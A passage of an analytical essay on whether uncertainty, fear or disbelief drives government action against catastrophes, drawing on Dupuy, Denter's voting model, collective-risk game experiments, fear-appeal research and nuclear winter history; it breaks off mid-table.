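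*National security risks*, a study of British strategy documents from 1998 to 2011, summarises how several security scholars have built on this. Securitization theory requires a speaker to identify a threat to survival, but Olaf Corry argues that this is no longer necessary where possible risks dominate political thinking. Scholars who follow Beck tend to be hopeful, and expect states to cooperate in preventing disasters that have no culprit. Others draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault and expect surveillance. Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, for example, argue that officials who worry about countless catastrophes they cannot know in advance end up monitoring the whole population, since anyone might turn out to be dangerous.

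The British documents support this only in part. The government began a classified National Risk Assessment in 2008, with a public version covering natural events, major accidents and malicious attacks, and its 2010 strategy used the phrase "an age of uncertainty". *National security risks* concludes that the rise of such language is significant but does not yet amount to a dramatic change in what officials mean by security. Some of the scholars also accept much of the insecurity view. Christopher Coker, whom the study quotes, writes that global risks "make us insecure" because they have become endless. On that account, uncertainty leads to action by making people insecure, so the two explanations are compatible.

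### Precaution and expert advice

The precautionary principle is milder. Governments adopted it as Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, but limited it to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. France's Barnier law of 1995 likewise calls for proportionate and economically acceptable measures.

Strictly speaking, both texts make the threatened damage the reason to act, not the uncertainty. The principle only stops a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. This is close to the reply about Iraq, but that reply starts to fail here because a law can refer to a threat without anyone feeling threatened.

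Since 1938, companies in the United States have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. An official reviewing a new antihistamine wants to see trials because nobody yet knows what the drug does, and she stops asking once she has good results. She is not afraid of the drug, and her uncertainty is enough to explain her behaviour. A defender of the insecurity claim could point out that Congress passed the law after a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about a hundred people in 1937. That is a fair point about the law, but it does not explain the thousands of decisions officials have made under it since, most of them about drugs that had frightened nobody.

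Officials can also consult experts simply because they are confused. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that when problems are technical and their effects hard to trace, policymakers may not know what their country's interests are. They then turn to "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. These experts explain the problem and narrow the options. If members of the same network advise several governments, those governments may come to want the same policy. Haas also thought that policymakers turn to experts more readily after a shock or a crisis, so fear may still affect how often they ask and how closely they listen.

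Stein (2024), in *Radical uncertainty and pragmatism*, gives some reason to doubt that leaders admit their ignorance this easily. She writes that when leaders face uncertainty, they hide it (often by turning it into numbers), put off the decision, or acknowledge it and proceed by trial and error. Advisers dislike saying "I do not know", even in private.

One of her examples is the meeting at which President Obama and his advisers discussed whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA team was 95% certain. Most of the others said about 80%, and a few went as low as 30 or 40%. Obama decided that the odds were 50-50, and later complained that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty". He ordered the raid anyway. It would be odd to say that the uncertainty drove him to it, since the possibility of finding bin Laden there justified the gamble.

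So uncertainty seems to lead governments to act, but mostly in ways that place little burden on the government itself, such as asking for advice, keeping a register of risks or making companies test their products. None of these cases shows uncertainty alone leading a government to take on a burden as heavy as an invasion.

### Knowing without believing

Dupuy argued at a Stanford conference in 2005 that the precautionary principle misunderstands why people fail to act. Before anyone had heard of precaution, he said, governments waited for disasters to happen even when they were sure they were coming. In his view, the obstacle is that people find it impossible to believe the worst will occur, and uncertainty is "at most an alibi".

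Dupuy's favourite illustration is the philosopher Henri Bergson's memory of 4 August 1914, when he learned that Germany had declared war on France. Until that day, Bergson wrote, the war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. It then became real with surprisingly little fuss. Dupuy thinks that people generally do not regard catastrophes as possible until they happen, and that soon afterwards the catastrophes seem normal. He also relies on what the English researcher David Fleming called the "inverse principle of risk evaluation", by which a community recognises a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist.

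Dupuy's main case is climate change. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he notes that forecasts of warming by 2100 ranged from about two to six degrees Celsius, and that half of this range came from not knowing what policies people would adopt. He calls it absurd to suggest that we fail to act because we do not know how we will act.

Explaining inaction by uncertainty isn't quite as absurd as Dupuy makes it sound. A government may hold back because it doesn't know whether other governments will cut their emissions, since its own cuts would achieve little alone. The other half of the range was scientific uncertainty, which the firms that followed the tobacco industry's example worked hard to exploit. In the paper he wrote with Alexei Grinbaum, Dupuy himself allows that the large uncertainty about warming might have had "a paralysing effect". If it did, uncertainty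 was partly a cause of inaction and not just an alibi for it.

It is also hard to tell disbelief from selfishness. A minister may believe that serious warming will come after his retirement and still prefer not to raise fuel taxes before the next election. If an observer infers disbelief from his inaction, then using disbelief to explain the inaction is circular, as the insecurity claim can be. Dupuy gives striking examples but no way to measure belief independently of action.

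His criticisms of the precautionary principle itself are stronger. The principle requires measures "proportionate" to a danger, but nobody can judge what is proportionate when the damage is unknown. It also depends on officials knowing that they are uncertain. If they don't know what they are missing, which also worried Rumsfeld, they can't tell whether the principle applies.

Dupuy also thinks that more research may not help. Since the statistician Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, decision theorists have treated every uncertainty as a gap in someone's knowledge and filled it with a subjective probability, which removes Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. But some systems, such as the climate or a fishery, can absorb much damage and then change abruptly. While the threshold is far away, further damage appears almost harmless in a cost-benefit analysis, and by the time warning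 signs appear it may be too late. Dupuy attributes this unpredictability both to the system itself and to our limits as observers. He may be right, but his examples do not show that research is useless. Learning roughly where a threshold lies would be very useful, even if nobody could place it exactly.

### Treating the catastrophe as certain

Dupuy took much of his remedy from the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who called for a "heuristics of fear" in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Jonas thought that people find out what they value by imagining its loss, and that when the stakes are high enough they should give more weight to a bad forecast than to a good one. But the harm from new technology will mostly fall on people not yet born, so fear of it does not come naturally, as fear of a fire does. Jonas therefore argued that people have a duty to picture the distant harm and a further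 duty to summon up the appropriate feeling. He thus saw fear as something people ought to work at, rather than something that happens to them, as in the insecurity claim.

Dupuy doubts that imagination is enough while people think of the future as unreal. In the ordinary view, which he calls "occurring time", the future branches into many possibilities, and a prevented disaster is just one that never happens. He proposes that people think instead in "projected time", where the future is as fixed as the past, and imagine themselves looking back at the present from after the catastrophe.

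He takes his model from a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of warning about a flood that nobody believes in, so he dresses in mourning. When people ask who has died, he says that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false".

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look mistaken afterwards. People laugh at the prophet for predicting a disaster they prevented, and they don't thank him if it comes. Jonas thought this a great injustice, and in a passage Dupuy quotes, he wrote of such alarmists, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The problem is also practical, because voters rarely reward a minister for a flood that did not happen, and each success makes the next warning harder to believe.

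The paradox is worse for Dupuy than for an ordinary forecaster. Someone who says "there will be a flood unless we build a wall" has said nothing false if the wall goes up and the town stays dry. But Dupuy wants people to treat the flood as fixed, and if they then prevent it, it was not fixed. He recognizes this objection and responds by aiming for an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it, "barring an accident". He gives the accident a small probability, ε. Because ε is above zero, the catastrophe remains part of the future and can keep frightening people, who therefore avoid it with probability 1 − ε.

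Dupuy applies the same idea to nuclear deterrence. Bryar, in the review *MAD Thinking*, explains the problem it is meant to solve. Deterrence has to work perfectly, because humanity might not survive a single failure. But if it worked perfectly, nobody would believe the weapons could ever be used, and the threat would stop deterring. Dupuy concludes that nuclear war has to remain a real part of the future for deterrence to prevent it. The absence of a nuclear attack since 1945 cannot confirm this, because luck or ordinary caution could also explain it.

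Ordinary probability can remove the contradiction without assuming a fixed future. Suppose an official announces that a disaster has probability r, and that people who hear this take precautions which bring the true probability to 0.5 × (1 − r). If she announces 0%, nobody takes precautions and the true probability is 50%. If she announces 100%, people prevent the disaster completely. Both announcements are wrong. If she announces one third, she is right, because 0.5 × (1 − 1/3) is also one third. With a public that reacts more strongly, so that the true probability is 0.5 × (1 − r)^10, the accurate announcement falls to about 13%. It can never be zero, because a public that heard "zero" would take no precautions.

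That remainder behaves much like Dupuy's ε. He would reject the comparison, since he denies that the accident is one branch of a fork and likens it to a quantum superposition. He also says that the argument holds for any ε above zero but fails at zero. It is hard to see why a one-in-a-trillion chance of the accident should restrain a government if a zero chance would not.

So one can state the proposal coherently, but that does not solve the problem Dupuy began with. If people cannot believe a warning, they will not react to r, and the probability will stay at 50% whatever the official announces. Dupuy needs some reason to think that presenting a catastrophe as fixed would make it more believable. If Fleming's principle is right, and communities admit a danger only when they see a way out, telling them that the future is settled should instead make them deny the danger more strongly. In the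 surveys described earlier, people who feared nuclear war gave it little attention partly because they thought they could do nothing about it.

Even the parable can be read differently. The carpenter plainly does not think everyone's death is fixed, or he would stay at home. Noah persuades him with a performance that makes the loss easy to imagine, and with an ark he can help build. Jonas's advice would explain this well enough without the new theory of time.

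### A model of voters who look away

The economist Philipp Denter has worked out formally how alarming news could leave a government less willing to act. Denter (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction*, a model he first presented in 2024, begins with two politicians who care only about winning an election. Climate change is either mild or severe. The politicians know which it is, and each promises either a weak policy, suited to mild change, or a strong one, suited to severe change. The voters end up with these payoffs:

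| | Weak policy wins | Strong policy wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Climate change is mild** | 0 | −1 |
| **Climate change is severe** | −Δ − β | −Δ |

Here Δ is the harm from severe climate change that no policy can prevent, and β is the further harm that the strong policy would avoid. The 1 is the cost of a strong policy that turns out to be unnecessary. At the start, voters think severe change unlikely enough that they prefer the weak policy. Each then receives a piece of news that is informative but not conclusive. Denter assumes that if they all read their news honestly, a majority would vote for the right policy.

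But his voters also feel better or worse now, depending on what they expect to happen later. So each voter chooses how seriously to take the news she receives. She can treat it as proof, ignore it or do anything in between. In the basic version, there is no penalty for fooling herself. A single vote never decides the election, so she has no practical reason to be accurate.

Suppose β is 2 and Δ is 3. A voter who expects the strong policy to win anticipates a utility of −3 if climate change is severe and −1 if it is mild. If she expects the weak policy to win, the figures are −5 and 0. Either way, it is more comfortable to think that climate change is mild, so she ignores bad news and treats even faint good news as proof.

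Now let Δ be 0.5. If she expects the strong policy, severe change gives her −0.5 and mild change gives her −1, because in a mild world the country would be paying for a policy it didn't need. She is now happier believing that change will be severe, as long as she thinks the strong policy has a better than 83% chance of winning (the threshold is (β + Δ)/(β + 1)).

Denter's main result follows from this difference. When Δ is greater than 1, there is only one equilibrium (an outcome in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour), and in it both politicians promise the weak policy even when they know that climate change is severe. When Δ is 1 or less, that outcome is still possible, but so is a good one, in which voters trust politicians to choose the right policy, believe their own news and get the policy they need. Denter concludes that describing climate change as a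 catastrophe may backfire.

The voters in his model look away because of the harm they cannot escape. The harm that a good policy would prevent does not rule out the good outcome, although a larger β raises the amount of trust that outcome requires. A campaigner could therefore accept the model and still describe terrible harms, provided she also explained how to avoid most of them.

The result depends heavily on self-deception being easy. Denter shows that if it is hard enough for voters, they read the news honestly and politicians follow. Politicians who care enough about the public's welfare can also reach the good outcome, although the bad one remains possible. Some qualification like these must often apply in practice. For any real catastrophe, the unavoidable harm could easily exceed the cost of an unnecessary policy, and under the basic model governments would then never take strong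 measures against it. Yet they did so in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Denter's evidence is thin, as he more or less admits. Across 19 democracies, he found that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of people who trust the government was associated with an increase of nearly half a standard deviation on an index of climate policy. But the sample is small, and the Scandinavian countries, which score high on both, may differ from the rest in many other ways. The finding also fits his model awkwardly, because trust makes a difference in the model only when Δ is 1 or less. If the correlation does reflect the model's mechanism, voters in these countries cannot regard climate change as catastrophic in Denter's sense.

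He also cites polls in which the share of Americans who said they cared a great deal about climate change rose from 36% in 2016 to 44% in 2018, then fell to 37% in 2023. People began to search more often for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" around 2019. The timing fits his argument, but the pandemic and a rise in inflation during the same years gave Americans other things to care about.

Denter's model supports Dupuy's diagnosis but casts doubt on his cure, because a fixed catastrophe is the most extreme case of harm that nobody can escape. The model is also consistent with the claim that insecurity moves governments. Its voters fail to get a strong policy because they have convinced themselves not to feel threatened. The model challenges only the assumption that stronger evidence makes people feel less secure.

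### What each view predicts

The three views differ most clearly about what should happen as evidence of a danger grows stronger while the danger itself stays the same.

| View | What happens as the evidence grows stronger | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Perceived insecurity moves governments** | Governments do more only if the evidence makes leaders or the public feel threatened. They may also do more after a fright that adds no evidence. | Costly measures that follow new evidence although neither leaders nor the public felt more threatened. |
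| **Uncertainty moves governments** | Precaution and expert consultation begin early, while the evidence is weak. As the evidence settles the question, officials have less need of either. | Governments that do nothing while the danger is uncertain and act only once scientists are nearly sure. |
| **Disbelief holds governments back** | Very little changes until a disaster happens or people see a solution, according to Dupuy. In Denter's model, support for action can fall if the news is mostly about harm that nobody can avoid. | Strong measures against a disaster that has not happened, soon after the evidence improves and before anyone has a remedy to offer. |

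## What experiments show about uncertainty, fear and cooperation

In a laboratory, researchers can change how much people know about a danger without changing the danger itself, which is almost never possible when studying historical events. Economists have used such experiments to test whether uncertainty stops a group from protecting itself. Psychologists have tested whether frightening people changes what they think and do.

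### A group that may lose its savings

Much of the economic work builds on a game that the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed for *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Players knew this probability from the start. They never got their contributions back, because the researchers spent a successful group's fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

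A fair share is €20. Suppose the other five players give €100 between them, so that one player's €20 decides whether the group succeeds.

| Chance of losing everything | What she keeps if she gives €20 | What she can expect to keep if she gives nothing | Groups that reached €120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups did better when they had a stronger financial reason to pay. At a 10% risk of loss, paying nothing made financial sense, since a group that gives nothing can expect to keep €36 a head and a group that reaches the target keeps €20. At 50%, the two options start out equal in expected value, but paying can become the better choice as the game goes on. A player who has already given €16 and whose last €4 is decisive can keep €20 by paying, or an expected €12 by refusing. Most of the groups facing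 the 50% risk still failed.

The failures at a 90% risk of loss are the most puzzling. If the group fails, a player who gave €20 can expect to keep €2, compared with €4 if she gave nothing, so she risks little by giving. On these figures, she should give if she thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the others will contribute exactly their €100. She is tempted to give nothing because she hopes the others will cover her share as well, which would let her keep €40.

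The danger in this game was also immediate. In a later experiment by Milinski and an international team, described in the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, players cooperated less when the reward for success came weeks later, and less still when the benefit went to future generations. Many catastrophic risks are more like these delayed versions of the game.

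### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Milinski's players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to stay safe. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when people don't know this, and they distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Threshold uncertainty means not knowing how much pressure will trigger a catastrophe, and impact uncertainty means not knowing how bad the catastrophe will be.

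In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

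If everyone buys 15 chips, each student pays €6, receives €7.50 and finishes with €32.50. If one student buys none while the others buy 15 each, the group has 135 chips, short of the 150 it needs. She saves her €6 but loses €15, and finishes with €22.75. So she has no reason to hold back if she expects the others to pay. But if she expects nobody else to pay, she does better to keep her money, because she can't reach 150 alone. Economists call this a coordination game. It has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the players' main problem is trusting each other enough to settle on the good one.

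If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, the group can be sure of safety by buying 200, which leaves each student with €30. But a student who drops her ten expensive chips saves €10. She gives up €0.50 in payments and raises the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which costs her €1.50 on average, so she can expect €38. If all ten students reason like this, the group buys 100 chips, the catastrophe is certain and each student finishes with €20. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does better by holding back, almost regardless of what the others do, but everyone ends up worse off when all hold back.

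The same arithmetic shows why impact uncertainty matters less. In that version of the game, the loss could range from €10 to €20, and the threshold stayed at 150. Even with a loss of only €10, a student who bought nothing would finish with €27.75, less than the €32.50 she could have had by paying her share.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran ten groups in each version. With everything known, eight groups avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the other two a single student broke a pledge badly enough to make the group fail. With only the impact uncertain, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold was uncertain, none did, whether or not the impact was also uncertain. Groups bought an average of 151 and 156 chips in the two versions with a known threshold, but only 77 and 80 in the two with an uncertain one.

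The students who faced an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average against about 150, and pledged slightly more. Most of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, they explained that they had used proposals to encourage other people to contribute. Governments that announce a demanding climate target and then miss it may also be trying to encourage others to contribute.

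The finding about impact uncertainty comes from an experiment in which the loss was always serious, between €10 and €20. When people disagree about whether a real danger exists at all, the possible impact includes no loss. The theory predicts that even this would make no difference to a risk-neutral player as long as the average loss stayed the same, but the experiment did not test it.

### How much uncertainty is too much

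The model also predicts the exact point at which cooperation should break down. An expensive chip costs the buyer €0.95 after she gets her €0.05 back. In return, it makes the catastrophe slightly less likely. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of R chips, one more chip cuts the probability by 1/R, which is worth 15/R euros to her. The chip pays for itself only if

15/R ≥ 0.95

so R can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five versions of the game and 500 students. The average threshold was always 150.

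| Where the threshold may lie | What one more chip saves the buyer on average | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | €15 if decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the six groups that fell short of certain safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Widening the range by five chips on either side was enough to remove that chance completely. (The results for the known threshold and for the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so these appear to be the same games and not a repetition.)

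*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a less dramatic result from a more recent experiment. It again used groups of six, with $40 per player and ten rounds, and involved 240 people in 40 groups. Some groups knew that they needed $120, while the others knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between $0 and $240. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Accounting for where the threshold might have fallen, groups that knew the target had an average 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for those that did not.

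It isn't clear that uncertainty made these groups cooperate badly. Because the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the players could guarantee safety only by contributing everything they had. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that a group maximising its joint earnings would contribute $106.67 and accept a 56% chance of catastrophe. The groups contributed $101.40 on average, about $5 less. They escaped catastrophe less often than the groups with a known target mainly because safety had become too expensive. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, by contrast, the students could afford safety but didn't contribute enough to secure it.

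Halfway through the game, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range for the threshold. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no clear difference. Groups told that it lay between $108 and $132 gave significantly more in the second half, and their average chance of escape was 61%. That is higher than 42%, but with ten groups of each kind the difference could easily be due to chance. Only two of these ten groups reached $132, although it would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120. Players given this narrower range mostly aimed for the middle of it, which left them about a 50% chance of disaster.

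Knight's distinction between known and unknown odds has had less consistent effects in laboratory experiments. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments in which some groups knew how likely each possible threshold was and others did not. Groups that knew the odds did better in some experiments, but in others the difference was not significant. The review also mentions an exception to the general pattern, an experiment in which two groups interacted and uncertainty increased cooperation.

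### What money can explain

Barrett and Dannenberg write that "the fear of crossing a dangerous threshold" can make cooperation almost certain. In their model, this fear is only the prospect of losing €15. A computer program with no feelings, written to earn as much as possible, would also pay when the threshold is known and keep its money when it is not. The students did not know that the game was related to the climate, and the researchers arranged the payments so that nobody could lose their own money.

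These experiments therefore support one part of the claim that insecurity moves politics, the part about uncertainty and delay. They show that uncertainty about a threshold can stop a group from acting even when every member would gain if they all acted, but not that feeling insecure makes people act. To show that, a researcher would have to keep the €15 and the threshold the same and frighten half the groups, perhaps with a film of a flood.

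With the threshold between 100 and 200, the model predicts that players who care only about their own money will buy nothing, but the groups of students bought 77 chips on average. Over a third of the students bought exactly the ten cheap ones. Fear might have contributed, but so might ordinary generosity, which was very cheap here, since ten chips cost €1 and earned the rest of the group €4.50. Players often give something even in prisoners' dilemmas that involve no catastrophe.

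Other experiments suggest that what players tell each other also matters. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when members could communicate how they felt and what they expected. Determined free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became more willing to keep paying when the group had fallen behind. This is closer to a test of feelings than the poker chips are, but a player who says "I am worried" also tells the others that he or she will probably pay.

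Threshold uncertainty stops the group in Barrett and Dannenberg's game because each member hopes to save money at the others' expense. If one person controlled all ten accounts, she would buy 200 chips and be safe, because she would bear the whole loss herself. Threshold uncertainty is therefore a good explanation of why 190 governments fail to agree on emissions, but it doesn't explain well why a single government neglects a dam on its own territory.

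Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups contributed more when they faced a threshold whose location was unknown than when they faced no threshold. The possibility of a catastrophe therefore increased contributions, though seldom by enough to prevent it.

### Frightening people on purpose

Psychologists have studied fear more directly through fear appeals, messages that vividly describe a harm to persuade people to avoid it. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples, with about 27,000 people in all, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). On average, the messages had a modest effect, moving people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. About 58% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw a frightening message would score higher on these measures than a randomly chosen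 person who did not.

Frightening messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. An earlier meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen reached a similar conclusion, according to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of vaccination messages. Frightening messages also seem to work better when they ask people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, than when they ask people to keep doing something.

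*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which critics such as Gerjo Kok argue that frightening messages make people defensive and rarely succeed. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which the messages backfired. But when Brendan Nyhan's team showed parents pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, the parents became more likely to believe, falsely, that vaccines cause autism.

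There is less evidence about what people do than about what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared two flipcharts about tetanus, one with a fear appeal, and found no difference in uptake.

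Fear may not produce any particular action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses the psychologist Roy Baumeister's view that emotions mostly give people feedback on what they have done. A driver who frightens herself by overtaking on a bend learns not to do it again. People cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has not happened.

Health messages are also easier to act on than most warnings of catastrophe. A person frightened of tetanus can go to a clinic that afternoon. A person frightened of nuclear war can do very little alone, and actions such as voting or joining a march work only if many other people take part. Schuman and his colleagues found the same helplessness, and Denter's voters, who ignore bad news about harm they cannot escape, are an extreme case of it.

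### Climate messages in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the largest experiment here, tested eleven ways of persuading people about climate change on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was meant to make people feel bad about climate change. Others were meant to make it seem closer, had participants write to a member of a future generation, or told them how many scientists agree. A comparison group read a passage from a literary text.

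The researchers then measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, each from 0 to 100. They also decided whether to share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight trees.

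The message that evoked negative emotion increased sharing of a warning about climate change the most, by 12.1%. It also seems to have reduced the number of trees planted, so it probably made people less willing to work. No message increased tree planting in the main analysis. The letter to a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points, and making climate change seem closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points.

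The time the messages took, rather than the emotions they raised, may explain part of the fall in tree planting. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, and people who have spent longer on a survey have less patience for a tedious task at the end. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, five of the other messages appeared to increase planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Participants also began with an average belief score of about 86 out of 100, which left little room for any message to raise it.

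Information that is not frightening can also fail to change behaviour. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a similar tournament published in 2025, found this when people were told the size of their own carbon footprint, a method that environmental agencies widely promote.

### A minute with nuclear winter

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) comes closer to the politics of catastrophe by asking people what their governments should do in a war. Ingram surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through an online polling company. Half first answered questions about nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause, and looked for a minute at two graphics about how many people might starve. The other half saw neither the questions nor the graphics.

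Everyone then read invented news reports from July 2023, in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and killed at least 15,000 people. They rated five possible responses, from a nuclear strike on Russia to a ceasefire ultimatum.

| | Support for a nuclear strike without the graphics | Support with the graphics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States** | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
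| **Britain** | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |

The university's press release, *Public awareness of 'nuclear winter' too low given current risks, argues expert* (2023), described these as falls of 16% and 13%, which are relative changes. In absolute terms, about three people in a hundred changed their answer.

Even that result is less certain than it looks. By a standard two-sided test, neither country's difference is significant alone (p is about 0.08 for the United States and 0.15 for Britain), although Ingram writes that all the figures in his main findings are statistically significant at the 95% level. When the two countries are combined, the fall is from 21.0% to 17.7% (p is about 0.02), so there probably was some effect. The report had a single author and, as ScienceAlert noted, had not been peer reviewed.

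Ingram also emphasises that the effect was much larger among voters for the governing parties. Among Democrats, 96 supported a strike without the graphics and 66 with them. That leaves 62 other American supporters without the graphics and 65 with them, so the entire American effect came from Democrats. Perhaps Democrats found the scientists more believable, or perhaps they felt more responsible for what President Biden would do. These numbers don't show which explanation is correct, and a pattern in one subgroup may also be luck.

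The survey also did not measure how frightened anyone was. The graphics gave people a reason to expect more deaths, so they may have changed minds by providing evidence rather than by causing fear. Ingram did ask respondents how much various considerations had influenced them, including the danger of famine and of all-out nuclear war, but he did not publish the answers, which would have been the best guide to why people changed their minds.

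People who learned that a nuclear war could be worse than they had thought became slightly less willing to support a nuclear strike. If the graphics did make them feel less secure, the insecurity led to restraint, unlike the fear in the cases of the Patriot Act and Iraq, which led to force. The people in this experiment were partly afraid of what their own side's weapons would do.

### From answers to governments

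A survey experiment of this kind can show that information changes some people's answers, because participants are randomly assigned to see it, but it can't show that the change would last a week, or until a war. Ingram's respondents answered calmly, minutes after seeing the graphics, and their answers had no consequences for them. Their opinions may also have been easy to change because they were weakly held. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, only 43% of Americans said they were even somewhat familiar with the effects of nuclear weapons.

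In a real crisis nobody would ask the public, since the American president can order a nuclear strike alone. Public opinion could matter more in peacetime, when a government decides how many weapons to keep and when it would use them, but Ingram's survey did not cover those decisions.

Voters have more time to influence policy when a danger develops slowly. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite research in which public support was the best predictor of whether governments adopted climate policies. That support may not have caused the adoption, because governments persuade voters as well as follow them, as President Bush did before the invasion of Iraq. A rise of 2.6 points in an average score also doesn't show how many people went from opposing a carbon tax to supporting one. A few people may have changed sides, or many who already agreed may have moved the slider a little further.

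Elections may also change how a group responds to a danger. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players elected representatives to play the collective-risk game for them and could later vote them out. The players tended to elect selfish representatives, who gave little and held out until fairer ones made up the difference. Groups could avoid the loss this way, and those with selfish representatives gained most. A voter who badly wants to prevent a catastrophe may therefore still prefer a leader who makes other countries pay to prevent it.

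## Nuclear winter: the main case for evidence that moved policy

Ingram's respondents looked at the science of nuclear winter for only a minute, but politicians and the public heard about it for years in the 1980s, while the United States and the Soviet Union argued over what to do with about 50,000 nuclear weapons. If evidence of a catastrophe that has never happened can move governments, it should have moved them then.

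Several scholars think the idea of nuclear winter influenced policy. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote that "knowing the worst cases can compel action", and gave the example of nuclear winter, which they said "galvanized public concern and nuclear disarmament efforts". This was one sentence in a paper about climate change. Beard and Bronson (2023) make a fuller argument in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*. They think scientists' concern about human survival may have influenced global policy most directly in the case of nuclear winter. They credit the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues with stirring up opposition to President Reagan's missile defence programme, inspiring a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985, and helping to keep the US and Soviet governments negotiating towards START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons.

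### Smoke, dust and a threshold

The theory of nuclear winter came partly from observations of Mars. In 1971 a dust storm covered the planet while an American spacecraft was orbiting it. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the air and left the ground much colder. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, Sagan (1983) explained that his group could accurately calculate the surface temperature from the amount of dust. The group then applied the method to volcanic eruptions on Earth.

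In *Twilight at Noon* (1982), the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued that a nuclear war would start enormous fires, and that the smoke would keep much of the sunlight from reaching the ground. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then calculated how cold it would get. Their paper, known as TTAPS after their initials, appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983.

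The group worked through several dozen imaginary wars. Sagan, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, described five of them for readers who were not scientists. (A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT.)

| War | Total yield | Explosions | What blocks the sunlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **City centres only** | 100 megatons | 1,000 | Smoke from 100 cities |
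| **Military targets only** | 3,000 megatons | 2,250 | Dust |
| **Main case** | 5,000 megatons | 10,400 | Smoke from cities and suburbs, and dust |
| **Military targets, pessimistic assumptions** | 5,000 megatons | 700 | Dust |
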